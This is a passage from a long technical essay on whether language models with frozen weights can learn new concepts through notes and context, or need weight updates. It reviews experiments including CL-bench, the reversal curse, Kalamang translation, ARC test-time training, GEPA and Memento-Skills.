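One commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to show that no transformer could simulate an expert's eight-hour working day, including navigating an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that a frozen model does such work without learning. He said a person who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do it too, just by recombining familiar things, the way anyone can picture a fuzzy pink microphone falling out of a helicopter. That may be right, but it makes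 his view hard to test, because we could attribute almost any success to recombination. A fair test needs material that was missing from the training data.

### A model without linear algebra

Byrnes proposes such a test using linear algebra, the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers (the tables are called matrices). Researchers would train a language model only on text from before linear algebra existed, or filter out everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

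His reason is that each concept has to be explained using the others. A typical sentence in the book connects matrices to row operations, or eigenvectors to determinants, and it means nothing to a reader who knows neither. The model has to understand enough of this in one forward pass to write a useful first token. For the second token it starts again with the same weights, and the book is as unintelligible as before. Whatever the model has written so far is more text that it has to interpret with those weights, like the book.

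A human student with the same books and a scratchpad would make progress over weeks or months. The scratchpad would matter little, because her brain changes as she studies and she comes to understand sentences that used to be gibberish. Even if she had her finished notes from the start, she would still need weeks of study. He expects the model to do no better with notes written by Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two of the subject's nineteenth-century founders.

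In another version, Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, gets a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He looks up a rule on laser safety but doesn't know what a laser is. One commenter objected that textbooks contain explanations and connections as well as lists of facts. Another had noticed that Claude understood books much better when it read them from beginning to end than when it could only look things up in them. He or she asked why reading a thousand books in an enormous context couldn't amount to studying them.

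Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it, so he relied on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts, and models struggle more in strange private codebases where many unfamiliar parts interact. All of this fits both his view and the weaker view that models do learn concepts from context, but slowly and badly.

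### Whether written tokens can carry an idea forward

The most persistent critic in the discussion replied that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass, because it can write down what it has worked out so far. If it works out in its last layers that a matrix transforms one list of numbers into another, it can write that down and use it in the first layers of the next pass.

Byrnes answered that the textbook presumably contains this already. He calls the book together with the model's own writing an "extended textbook". He holds that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The critic agreed that this claim would settle the matter if it were true.

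A small calculation shows part of what is wrong with the objection. If a table has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying each row by the list (1, 1) and adding gives 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is three times the original list, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the table. The list (1, 2) gives (4, 5), which isn't a multiple of (1, 2), so (1, 2) is not an eigenvector. A model that had never encountered the word "eigenvector" could follow written instructions for this test, because each pass would only have to do a bit of arithmetic that is already in the weights.

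The instructions for the test don't help with harder questions, such as why tables with this kind of symmetry always have eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Answering that means choosing which facts to combine. A reader who understands the concepts involved doesn't have to expand their definitions. The model could replace each term with its definition until only arithmetic is left, but the text grows quickly. If every concept rests on three simpler ones and the chain is five levels deep, a single statement expands into 3⁵ = 243 pieces.

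Byrnes's stronger point is that the model can't skip it either, because understanding linear algebra takes more consecutive steps than a forward pass has layers. He doesn't count the steps, but the definitions leading from lists to tables, products, determinants and eigenvectors form a chain of perhaps half a dozen, and a large model may have a hundred layers. A working grasp of a concept involves much more than its definition, and each step might use many layers, so a model might still run out of layers, but the limit on depth alone doesn't show that it would.

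The critic also argued that a key-value cache can do the job of updated weights. Once the model has written a good explanation of matrices, the cached vectors at the final full stop could hold a rich representation of the idea, which the model could use when processing later tokens. The critic saw little difference in principle, for predicting the next token, between changing this cache and changing the weights.

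Another commenter noticed a problem with the analogy. A token's early layers can read only the early-layer vectors of previous tokens, which have had little processing. The heavily processed vectors are in the upper part of the cache, so a new token reaches them only after going through most of its own layers. Only the chosen token carries information from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 8,000 numbers in the common 16-bit format takes up 128,000 bits. The critic accepted this description but thought that models might manage anyway.

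The critic then suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to write several versions, and to notice when one wasn't helping and look for another. This might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. The critic also doubted that AI research needs anything as deep as a new linear algebra, because researchers can still find plenty of easy improvements using existing concepts. By the end of the exchange, the critic thought it slightly less plausible than before, but still plausible, that a good enough explanation exists for some model in the near future.

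Byrnes replies to the proposal about reinforcement learning that no kind of training can teach a model how to learn continually, for the same reason that imitation can't. Some small-scale work suggests otherwise. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes an attempt to train networks to produce continual-learning algorithms, with tests on small image datasets such as handwritten digits. Based on a comparison with methods that start from pretrained models, the paper concludes that the approach needs further scaling up. So the strongest form of Byrnes's claim looks too strong for toy problems, but nobody has tested whether it holds for years of scientific work.

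### Whether the transformer is to blame

Some readers accepted that frozen transformers have this weakness but didn't think imitation caused it. One argued that the number of layers limits how many gradient steps a forward pass can imitate, so the weakness would remain whatever the model's weights were. A recurrent network with the right kind of state might not have it.

Byrnes agreed that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle use them to imitate another learner's billion weights. He strongly believes this will never happen in a practical system, because training wouldn't find such a network and running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the learner it imitates. He gave few details. His point about compute seems right for ordinary training by gradient descent, but nobody has shown that a learner designed for recurrent networks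 from the start would have to use that much more.

Another reader imagined a transformer whose first layer could look back at the last layer of the previous token. A sceptic might object that the fixed weights in that first layer still couldn't interpret new concepts. The reader answered that the weights would contain only a rule for learning, and the concepts would be in the changing numbers that the rule acts on. PlanTran, the small optical network with fixed weights, learned its unknown weight this way.

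In a separate exchange, a critic of Byrnes suggested combining the two routes. Imitation would select, from a large family of learning algorithms, the one whose behaviour best matches a human teacher's, and that algorithm would then make real gradient updates while in use. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle. However, it doesn't support the case for notes, because the resulting learner still updates its weights.

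The same critic agreed that in-context learning alone probably isn't enough, and had argued this more than most people. But the critic admitted that reasoning from this view had led to worse predictions about AI progress. They now lean slightly toward betting that small additions, such as occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning, will be enough.

### Algorithm distillation and the missing test

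In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind built something close to the frozen imitator of Breakout, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learners improving at many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better over repeated attempts at new tasks of the same kind. In one family of tasks, an agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room.

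Byrnes hesitates to accept this as a counterexample, although it sounds like a direct one. One commenter understood his complaint to be that the training and test tasks were too simple and too similar. If the tasks differ only in where the goal is, a transformer can solve them all by searching the room, remembering where the reward was, and going back there. A transformer that had learned this routine would show a rising curve on every new task without having learned how to learn anything else. Byrnes says that papers on the subject often fail to separate what the imitator learned about the tasks from what it learned about learning.

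The commenter pointed to a successor paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which an imitator trained on heavily altered versions of one task could apparently learn quite different ones. Byrnes wanted to know whether an imitator would keep improving past anything it had seen if it were trained on a record of the teacher that stopped well before the teacher's best performance. A real learning algorithm would keep improving, as the teacher itself would have. He found it suspicious that the paper didn't mention such an easy experiment.

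The commenter at first thought one of the graphs answered the question, because the imitator did far better than the teacher. But the graph showed only the beginning of the teacher's training. The imitator had learned from an abbreviated record, so the commenter worked out that the teacher must have run for about eight times as long. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat the last opponent in a video game, then sitting down and winning on the second try with the same strategy. The commenter conceded the point about that graph and became less confident about another one that seemed to show transfer to new tasks.

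A later system, OmniRL, is a better candidate. Its developers trained it on randomly generated tasks, and according to the commenter it adapts to standard tasks it has never seen, improving with experience as a learner would. But it doesn't beat competent agents trained in the usual way, and it works only with a finite set of situations and actions. Another reader reported a small recurrent network that imitated a standard rule for choosing between slot machines. It was trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning up to the hundredth. This is a small example of learning beyond the length of the training runs, but the rule only requires keeping a count and an average for each machine.

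None of these results settles whether an imitator can surpass its teacher by finding strategies it never saw. A convincing success would refute the Breakout argument for simple games. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the imitators so far have been small.

### Achilles and his notebook

Philosophers have long used a similar argument about written rules. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) begins with two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but doesn't see why he must accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles writes down a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this as well but asks for a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion,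 and months later Achilles is still writing down premises.

Gilbert Ryle generalised the problem in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the idea that acting intelligently always means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't consist entirely of knowing that certain statements are true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can act on what they know without considering it first, as when someone opens a door by turning the knob.

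The regress shows that a memory system's ability to apply notes can't come entirely from notes. Everyone in this dispute accepts that, because the frozen model has abilities from training. But a single general ability to follow instructions may be enough to apply new rules, as it is for a universal machine, so the regress doesn't show that each new rule needs a new ability.

Byrnes has to show empirically that a trained language model's general ability to follow text breaks down when the text contains many new concepts that depend on one another. The regress does not show this.

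### A language model from 1930

The closest experiment so far to the linear algebra one uses computer programming. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The books, newspapers and patents in that text contain plenty of mathematics but predate the digital computer. The researchers tested a series of such models on writing short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had a hundred tries at every problem.

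The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though their results improved slowly but steadily with scale. They succeeded only at writing one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or making small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that the model understands inverse functions.

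Byrnes would have expected this result, since the model copied and adjusted programs but didn't build much from the new ideas. But the test is a poor measure of what a strong model could do. It gave the models examples with no textbook to explain them. According to the model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, Talkie's context window is 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. The training text was also poor. In controlled experiments with equal computation, models trained on old texts transcribed from scans by conventional software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

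Filtering the training text is also difficult. Talkie can name the president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Removing every trace of linear algebra from a modern training set would be much harder, because the subject is used in physics, statistics and economics. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026, and thought they could collect enough old text to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model with a long context would make the experiment much more informative.

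### New knowledge in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models on material that experts invented or took from obscure sources. Its 500 contexts include the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language and records of experiments. Each of the 1,899 tasks has a context that contains everything needed to solve it. The model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge is almost no help by itself.

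Given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its result only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

These scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer fails if it misses any of them. A model with an independent 91% chance of meeting each one would solve about 21% of tasks with that many requirements. In one example, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery and tells the model to use a nonexistent function to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out the compulsory airspace request and the delivery details. It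 met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which requirements the models missed. GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. Of the answers that missed exactly one requirement, three quarters missed a local rule or format, such as using a prescribed warning label, rather than a requirement about the content of the answer. The paper describes most failures as near-misses, but only 281 tasks, about a fifth of all the failures, failed by a single requirement.

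They then had the model write down the requirements it found in the context before answering, check its draft against the list and repair what was wrong. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| System | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 22.6 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
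| The same, with its own list of requirements | 28.1 | 31.7 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 21.2 |

The method also raised Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. These gains support the critic who said that models can help themselves by writing. When asked to list the requirements, the model covered 94% of those in the local-rule category. It could evidently find them in the context, but it often failed to act on them. The figures are from July 2026, and models stronger than GPT-5.1 have come out since.

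Most CL-bench tasks differ considerably from the linear algebra experiment. A fictional legal system contains new laws, but any model already knows what laws, courts and precedents are. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new but the ability to reason with it comes from the model. The tasks on invented mathematical systems are the most similar to the experiment. Most models solved fewer than 15% of these, whereas every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules. Byrnes would predict this gap, but invented mathematics might be harder even for a model that had trained on it.

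*CLBench-V* (2026), a successor that adds images, tries to separate possible causes of failure. It has one level for finding evidence in the context, another for applying new information, and a third for learning new knowledge and transferring it. A model that passed the first two levels but failed the third would be much better evidence for his view than a low overall score.

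## Experiments that teach the same material through context and through weights

CL-bench gave models the new material only in context, so it doesn't measure whether a model fine-tuned on the fictional country's laws would have done better or worse. To compare the two methods, researchers place the same documents in a frozen model's context and fine-tune a copy of the model on them, then ask both versions the same questions.

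### Facts asked backwards

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of its datasets describes invented celebrities in single sentences, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. In the sentences about the celebrities used in the test, the name always comes before the description. The test reverses this order by giving the description and scoring four possible names.

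The frozen model chose the right name almost every time when it had the whole dataset in its context. The fine-tuned model almost never did, even though random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Earlier work called this failure the reversal curse.

The training loss partly explains this result. A model that trains on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" has to predict the film after reading the name, but never the reverse. In a toy model with one weight from the name to the film and another from the film to the name, the sentence produces a gradient only for the first. The second stays at zero however often training repeats the sentence. Real networks don't store facts this neatly, but the fine-tuned model behaved roughly as if it did. A model with the sentence in its context only has to find the film in the text and copy the name beside it.

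The near-zero score makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The training set also included celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, at the end of the sentence. The fine-tuned model was biased toward those names regardless of the description, which pushed its score below chance.

Context still beat fine-tuning on reversed questions about a hundred nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but by a smaller margin. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words made the context harder to use. To check, they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, and the frozen model's score dropped considerably. This fits Byrnes's view that a model reads unfamiliar material badly, although a new word for a familiar thing is much easier than a new concept.

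Their largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping the real relations between them but using invented words for everything. Dogs become "gruds" and mammals become "abmes". Readers can combine facts from the 2,200 short articles to work out others that no article states, for example by combining "gruds are abmes" with "abmes are rony" (warm-blooded). Learning from context worked moderately better than fine-tuning on this dataset, even though the frozen model was given only an eighth of the articles because longer contexts made its answers worse. With fine-tuning alone, the model also answered some reversed questions correctly. If the training articles say that birds include eagles, and other articles say that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds without reversing a sentence. Both methods did badly on categories for which the articles gave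 only one fact.

The result also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the material in context worked less well than fine-tuning on some questions, including those that combine two facts.

Lampinen and colleagues then improved fine-tuning by adding inferences to the training data. To generate them, they had a language model read the training documents in its context and write down what followed, such as rephrasings, reversals and connections between documents. From "trillips are taller than zax" it could write "zax are shorter than trillips". Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as learning from context on the celebrity test, and better on many of the others. The weights could evidently hold the reversed facts, but gradient descent on sentences in the original order didn't produce them.

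If the billing company consolidates its note about tenths of a cent by fine-tuning the assistant on that sentence alone, the assistant may recite it and still not recognise an invoice that is ten times too high. The company would do better to have the frozen model write out the note's consequences first, and then train the assistant on all of them. That takes extra computing, and it helps only with questions that resemble the consequences the model wrote out.

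A smaller experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. The researchers invented a distorted version of differentiation, in which $35^x \times \sin x$, for instance, becomes

$$\sin x \times 35^x + x^{35} \times \text{meep}(x)$$

where "meep" is their made-up replacement for the sine. With four or eight examples, context generally did better. As they added examples, the frozen model's score hardly changed, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. The two routes therefore have different learning curves, and which one looks better depends on how many examples the experimenter provides.

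### Learning what nobody asked about

In the classic experiments on latent learning, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry, they ran straight to the food. They had learned where it was even though they had no use for it at the time.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that gradient descent usually fails at this, and that the reversal curse is one example of this failure. They trained transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each assigning codes to 40 symbols. Some training documents define a codebook, some use one to encode a message, and some do both. For some codebooks, a few symbols appear in the definition but never in an encoded message.

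The trained model could recite the definitions, including those symbols, and could encode the symbols correctly when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it failed almost completely, although it had learned everything the task required. The researchers then added oracle retrieval, which places a relevant training document in the context along with some irrelevant ones. The model then encoded the symbols very well and answered reversed questions it had failed before. Irrelevant documents alone made no substantial difference.

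The paper also includes a version of the rat experiment. An agent trained to walk to 15 of the 20 objects in a maze, then had to find the other five, which it had passed many times. Retrieving its earlier walks improved its scores on those five, but they stayed far below its scores on the 15 it had trained on.

Oracle retrieval has a large advantage over a real search program, because the researchers chose the right document and a search program might not. Its benefit also depended on the training data. When the researchers removed the documents that showed a fact and its use together, the model with oracle retrieval got only about 12% of the reversed questions and about 6% of the codebook questions right. It had retrieved documents throughout training and at test time, but had never learned to use them well. Some of a memory system's flexibility therefore comes from weights that already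 encode how to use a text. A large language model presumably learns this skill from ordinary documents, which often state something and then rely on it.

Some results appear to contradict the claim about gradient descent. In one, a model was trained on two separate statements, that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model answered in German. In another, from *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), models trained on the code of functions could later work out the functions' results without the code in their context. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations between words might explain the Pangolin result, and that scores in such studies are usually low. They don't claim to know exactly where this kind of generalisation stops.

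Notes can fail in a similar way. Suppose that on Monday the engineer also mentioned that the ledger closes at midnight London time. The assistant leaves this out of its note because it had nothing to do with the discount. Months later, a customer asks why a payment has the wrong date, and the file doesn't include the closing time that could explain it.

In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) recommend storing all of an experience $E$ and extracting what a later task needs when that task arrives. Most memory systems instead store $f_T(E)$, the part of $E$ that seems useful for the current task $T$. The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes storage hardware and would benefit if everyone followed this advice. Still, their own simple experiments support it, and so does a 2026 benchmark that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe in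 their survey, *Always-On Agents*, in which a model that kept recent history in its context learned a hidden structure better than several specially designed memory systems.

*If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on longer stories, using *Hamlet* and a collection of synthetic scripts with models including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek R1. Methods that left the weights alone did significantly better than methods that changed them, though all the models forgot more as the interactions got longer. Questions about a story are mostly about what is in the text, and the celebrity experiment would also lead us to expect context to do better on such questions.

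### Rules that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn facts that no single training document stated. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five hidden cities with labels like "City 50337". The training data included about 5,000 noisy measurements for each hidden city, all to cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, but no document stated that City 50337 was Paris.

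After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, with no measurements in its context and no written reasoning. It also used the city it had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% even when the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. The training data contained no examples of identifying a city, but doing so presumably helped the model predict distances, so gradient descent favoured it.

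The other tasks were more abstract:

- Nineteen arithmetic functions had random names, and the model trained on their inputs and outputs. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simple ones, such as $x + 14$, but had trouble with more complicated ones.
- Some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Models trained on single flips gave poor estimates, but the researchers could tell from the probabilities in their answers which coin 22 of 24 models had trained on.
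- Some variables had hidden values of 0 or 1, and the training data showed only whether sums of several variables were odd or even. The model gave an average probability of 80% to the correct values.
- In the hardest task, each short list of numbers came from one of two functions, with no names to tell them apart. The model did better than the baseline at identifying the pair, but still badly.

The model could also compute the functions' inverses, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to invert simple functions, so it only had to learn which function each name stood for. It has no such knowledge to help it reverse an arbitrary link between a new name and a new film. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding to a model's own behaviour, reporting that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe the behaviour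 shown in their training examples.

For comparison, an unmodified GPT-3.5 received up to 200 of the training examples in its context. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even sums.

This is the best result for weights in this group of experiments, but the comparison was uneven. Fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 relevant examples for some questions, compared with 200 in context. The researchers doubt that this was the main cause of the gap, since going from 10 examples to 200 had made little difference. For some of the tasks, the frozen model also had enough information in 200 examples but didn't combine it. Distances to three known cities are normally enough to locate a fourth, though noise calls for a few more, and about 122 flips can distinguish the two coins with 90% confidence.

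The model also had to answer without writing anything down, which was probably a severe handicap because of the limits on its serial depth. If it could write, it could count the heads, or run a script that searches a list of cities for the best match. It could then save "City 50337 is Paris" as a note and look it up in later sessions like any other fact.

The researchers did not try to optimize in-context performance, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in preliminary runs. They also say they don't expect fine-tuning to outperform in-context learning in general. Their experiment does show that a model can learn a pattern through its weights without being told to look for it. A memory system has to start a search for the pattern, and getting it to do so may be harder than getting it to do the calculation.

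### A language from one book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no presence on the internet. Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark around it, Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a 500-page grammar and some further material. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate by reading the grammar in its context. But the grammar contains both explanations and translated example sentences, and the benchmark didn't test them separately.

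Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated them by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book. They scored its translations by how closely the characters and words matched a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Material in the context | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
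| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A small selection of the example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations alone roughly doubled the scores, but they gave no significant advantage to a model that already had the analysed sentences and word pairs. The last row also supports retrieval. A few well-chosen sentences helped more with writing Kalamang than the whole book did, and all 1,239 example sentences together, without the analysis, scored only 26.6.

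Aycock and colleagues compared context with weights using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The frozen model with all the example sentences in its context scored 7.3 for writing Kalamang and 22.9 for translating it into English. A version fine-tuned on the same sentences, with nothing in its context, scored 18.5 and 23.0. Fine-tuning was much better than context for writing Kalamang and about equal for translating it into English. The best scores, 28.8 and 33.1, came from the fine-tuned model when it also had the analysed sentences in its context.

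The two models aren't quite comparable, because Meta had trained the frozen one to follow instructions but not the fine-tuned one. A model of this size may also be poor at using long contexts, as Gemini Flash-8B was. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a specialised translation model with 1.3 billion weights, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book when translating into Kalamang.

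The model's failure to use the explanations resembles what Byrnes predicts for the linear algebra textbook, but it is weak evidence for his view. The book's concepts, such as word order and object markers, weren't new to a model that has read about hundreds of languages. The book was also written for linguists, and a textbook for learners might have helped more. The test had only 100 short sentences. When the model instead had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, a plain list of the language's grammatical features beat the whole book by up to 8 percentage points. So the model could use some grammatical knowledge when it came in a convenient form.

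The same material has since been used to test methods that fall between notes and ordinary fine-tuning. Hazy Research used it to test its trained key-value caches. *SIEVE* (2026), which presents a way to train weights from written guidance, breaks the material into units such as single grammar rules, groups of words and example sentences. For comparison, it also has a model read about 50,000 tokens of the book in a context window extended to fit them. A model reading beyond its normal window may do worse than one built for long texts, so if training the weights gave better results here, the comparison would need to be repeated with a model that handles long texts better.

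### Training on a single puzzle

ARC is a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The change might be to fill every enclosed shape with red.

Most language models did badly on ARC in 2024. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) showed that briefly training a model on each puzzle before it answered improved its results. A puzzle with only three example pairs provides very little to train on, but a program can hide each pair in turn and train the model to produce it from the other two. It can then rotate, reflect or recolour the grids to make more exercises. After each puzzle, the system discards the weight changes and starts the next puzzle with the original weights.

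The example pairs remain in the context when the model answers, so this method uses both context and weights. Training made the model better at using those examples. Nothing it learned lasted beyond the puzzle, so the method isn't continual learning, though a system could save the weight changes and load them for similar puzzles.

A model with fixed weights could also solve many of these puzzles. In the same year, Redwood Research reported about 50% on ARC by having GPT-4o write a large number of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. That version of ARC is no longer hard for the leading models, so neither result is strong evidence about what current models need. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) is a controlled study of two more recent systems. As its title indicates, results depend on how much training a system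 gets both before it sees the puzzle and while it works on it. A comparison that fixes only one of these amounts can therefore favour either approach.

### Lessons from success and failure

A company often can't supply a book or a set of correct answers, but it can tell whether an attempt worked. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common form of reinforcement learning for this situation. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The method compares each reward with the average $\bar r$ of the group, using the spread $\sigma$ of the rewards as the unit:

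$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failures less likely. The score doesn't indicate which step made the difference. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

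*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the groups and the rewards but does not update the weights. Instead, a language model compares the attempts and writes down what the better ones did, and this text goes into the context for later attempts. In the billing case, the lesson might be to convert the ledger amounts before adding tax. The paper reports that lessons drawn from very few training examples improve a frozen model.

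*GEPA* (2025) introduces a related method that revises a system's prompts. A language model reads the records of some attempts, including any tool output, works out what went wrong and proposes a change to the prompt, which the method then tests. The method keeps the prompts that offer the best trade-offs across tasks, not just the one with the best average, because a prompt with a lower average may contain a useful lesson for certain tasks. It also combines lessons from the prompts it keeps.

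GRPO had 24,000 attempts in the comparison, but GEPA improved much faster and finished with a substantially higher score. GEPA also beat the leading earlier method for revising prompts by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on a 2025 set of competition mathematics problems.

The speed makes sense because a sentence about what went wrong contains much more information than a single score. If all four attempts fail with the same error message, a model that reads the message can still learn something. The higher final score is harder to interpret because GRPO was given 24,000 attempts, and a much longer run might overtake a prompt that has stopped improving. A written lesson also works only if the model can already carry it out, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen abilities that nobody knows how to describe, and none of these tasks resembles Patel's example of learning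 the saxophone.

Both methods were tested on a fixed kind of task, so we can't tell from the results whether an agent's notes would keep helping over months of varied work.

### Facts, relations, hidden rules and skills

The results look less contradictory when we sort them by what the system had to learn.

| What the system learned | Which route did better | What might change the result |
|---|---|---|
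| Single facts, asked about in a new way | Context, by a wide margin | Training on the facts' consequences as well |
| Relations spread over several documents | Context, by less | A weaker reader, or training on inferences |
| Hidden rules behind many examples | Weights | Letting the frozen model write out its reasoning |
| Producing a new language | Weights, in a small model | A stronger reader and better-chosen examples |
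| Skills with a score for each attempt | Revised prompts, for a limited number of attempts | Longer training, or a skill that is hard to describe |

Learning through context works best when a text states the lesson and the model has to apply it in a way nobody planned for. If no text states the lesson and thousands of examples each show only a little of it, training the weights works best. A memory system can also work out the rule from those examples and write it down, so that the model can then learn it through context.

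Once the engineer explained the ledger's tenths of a cent, they became a stated fact. Her sense of which modules tend to break together is closer to a hidden rule. A frozen model could look for the same pattern by counting failures in the repair records, if something prompts it to look and the records include the relevant details. A direct test would fine-tune one model on thousands of these records and give the same records to a frozen model that can reason in writing, run code and save its conclusions. Treutlein and colleagues left written reasoning to future work, and the other experiments in this section don't make this comparison either.

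## Whether agents that keep notes go on improving

An agent with notes can do better in its second month than in its first for two reasons. It may have more facts to look up, like the line about tenths of a cent in the billing assistant's file. Or it may have become better at billing work and make fewer mistakes even in a module it has never opened. New employees improve in both ways. Researchers have built many agents that write down lessons and reread them, and these agents often score higher as a result. But we can't tell from a higher score over a few hundred tasks which kind of improvement caused it or how long the improvement would last.

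### From five skills to 235

*Memento-Skills* stores its skills as folders of instructions and code that it can rewrite. It uses a frozen model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, and starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web. When the judge marks an answer wrong, the system rewrites or replaces the skill it identifies as the cause, saves a general tip for later tasks and tries the same question again.

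The researchers ran this loop on two sets of questions. GAIA has practical questions that take several steps and often a web search, and they used 100 for training and 65 for testing. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-written academic questions in eight subject areas, and they used 788 for training and 342 for testing.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions, first attempt | 65.1% | 30.8% |
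| Training questions, last round | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| New questions, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| New questions, no rewriting or new skills | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Skills in the library at the end | 41 | 235 |

The rise on the training questions is weak evidence of learning, because the system gets another try whenever the judge marks an answer wrong. An agent that learned nothing but had an independent 65.1% chance on each try would succeed at least once in three tries 96% of the time. (Real tries aren't independent, since some questions are simply too hard for the model.)

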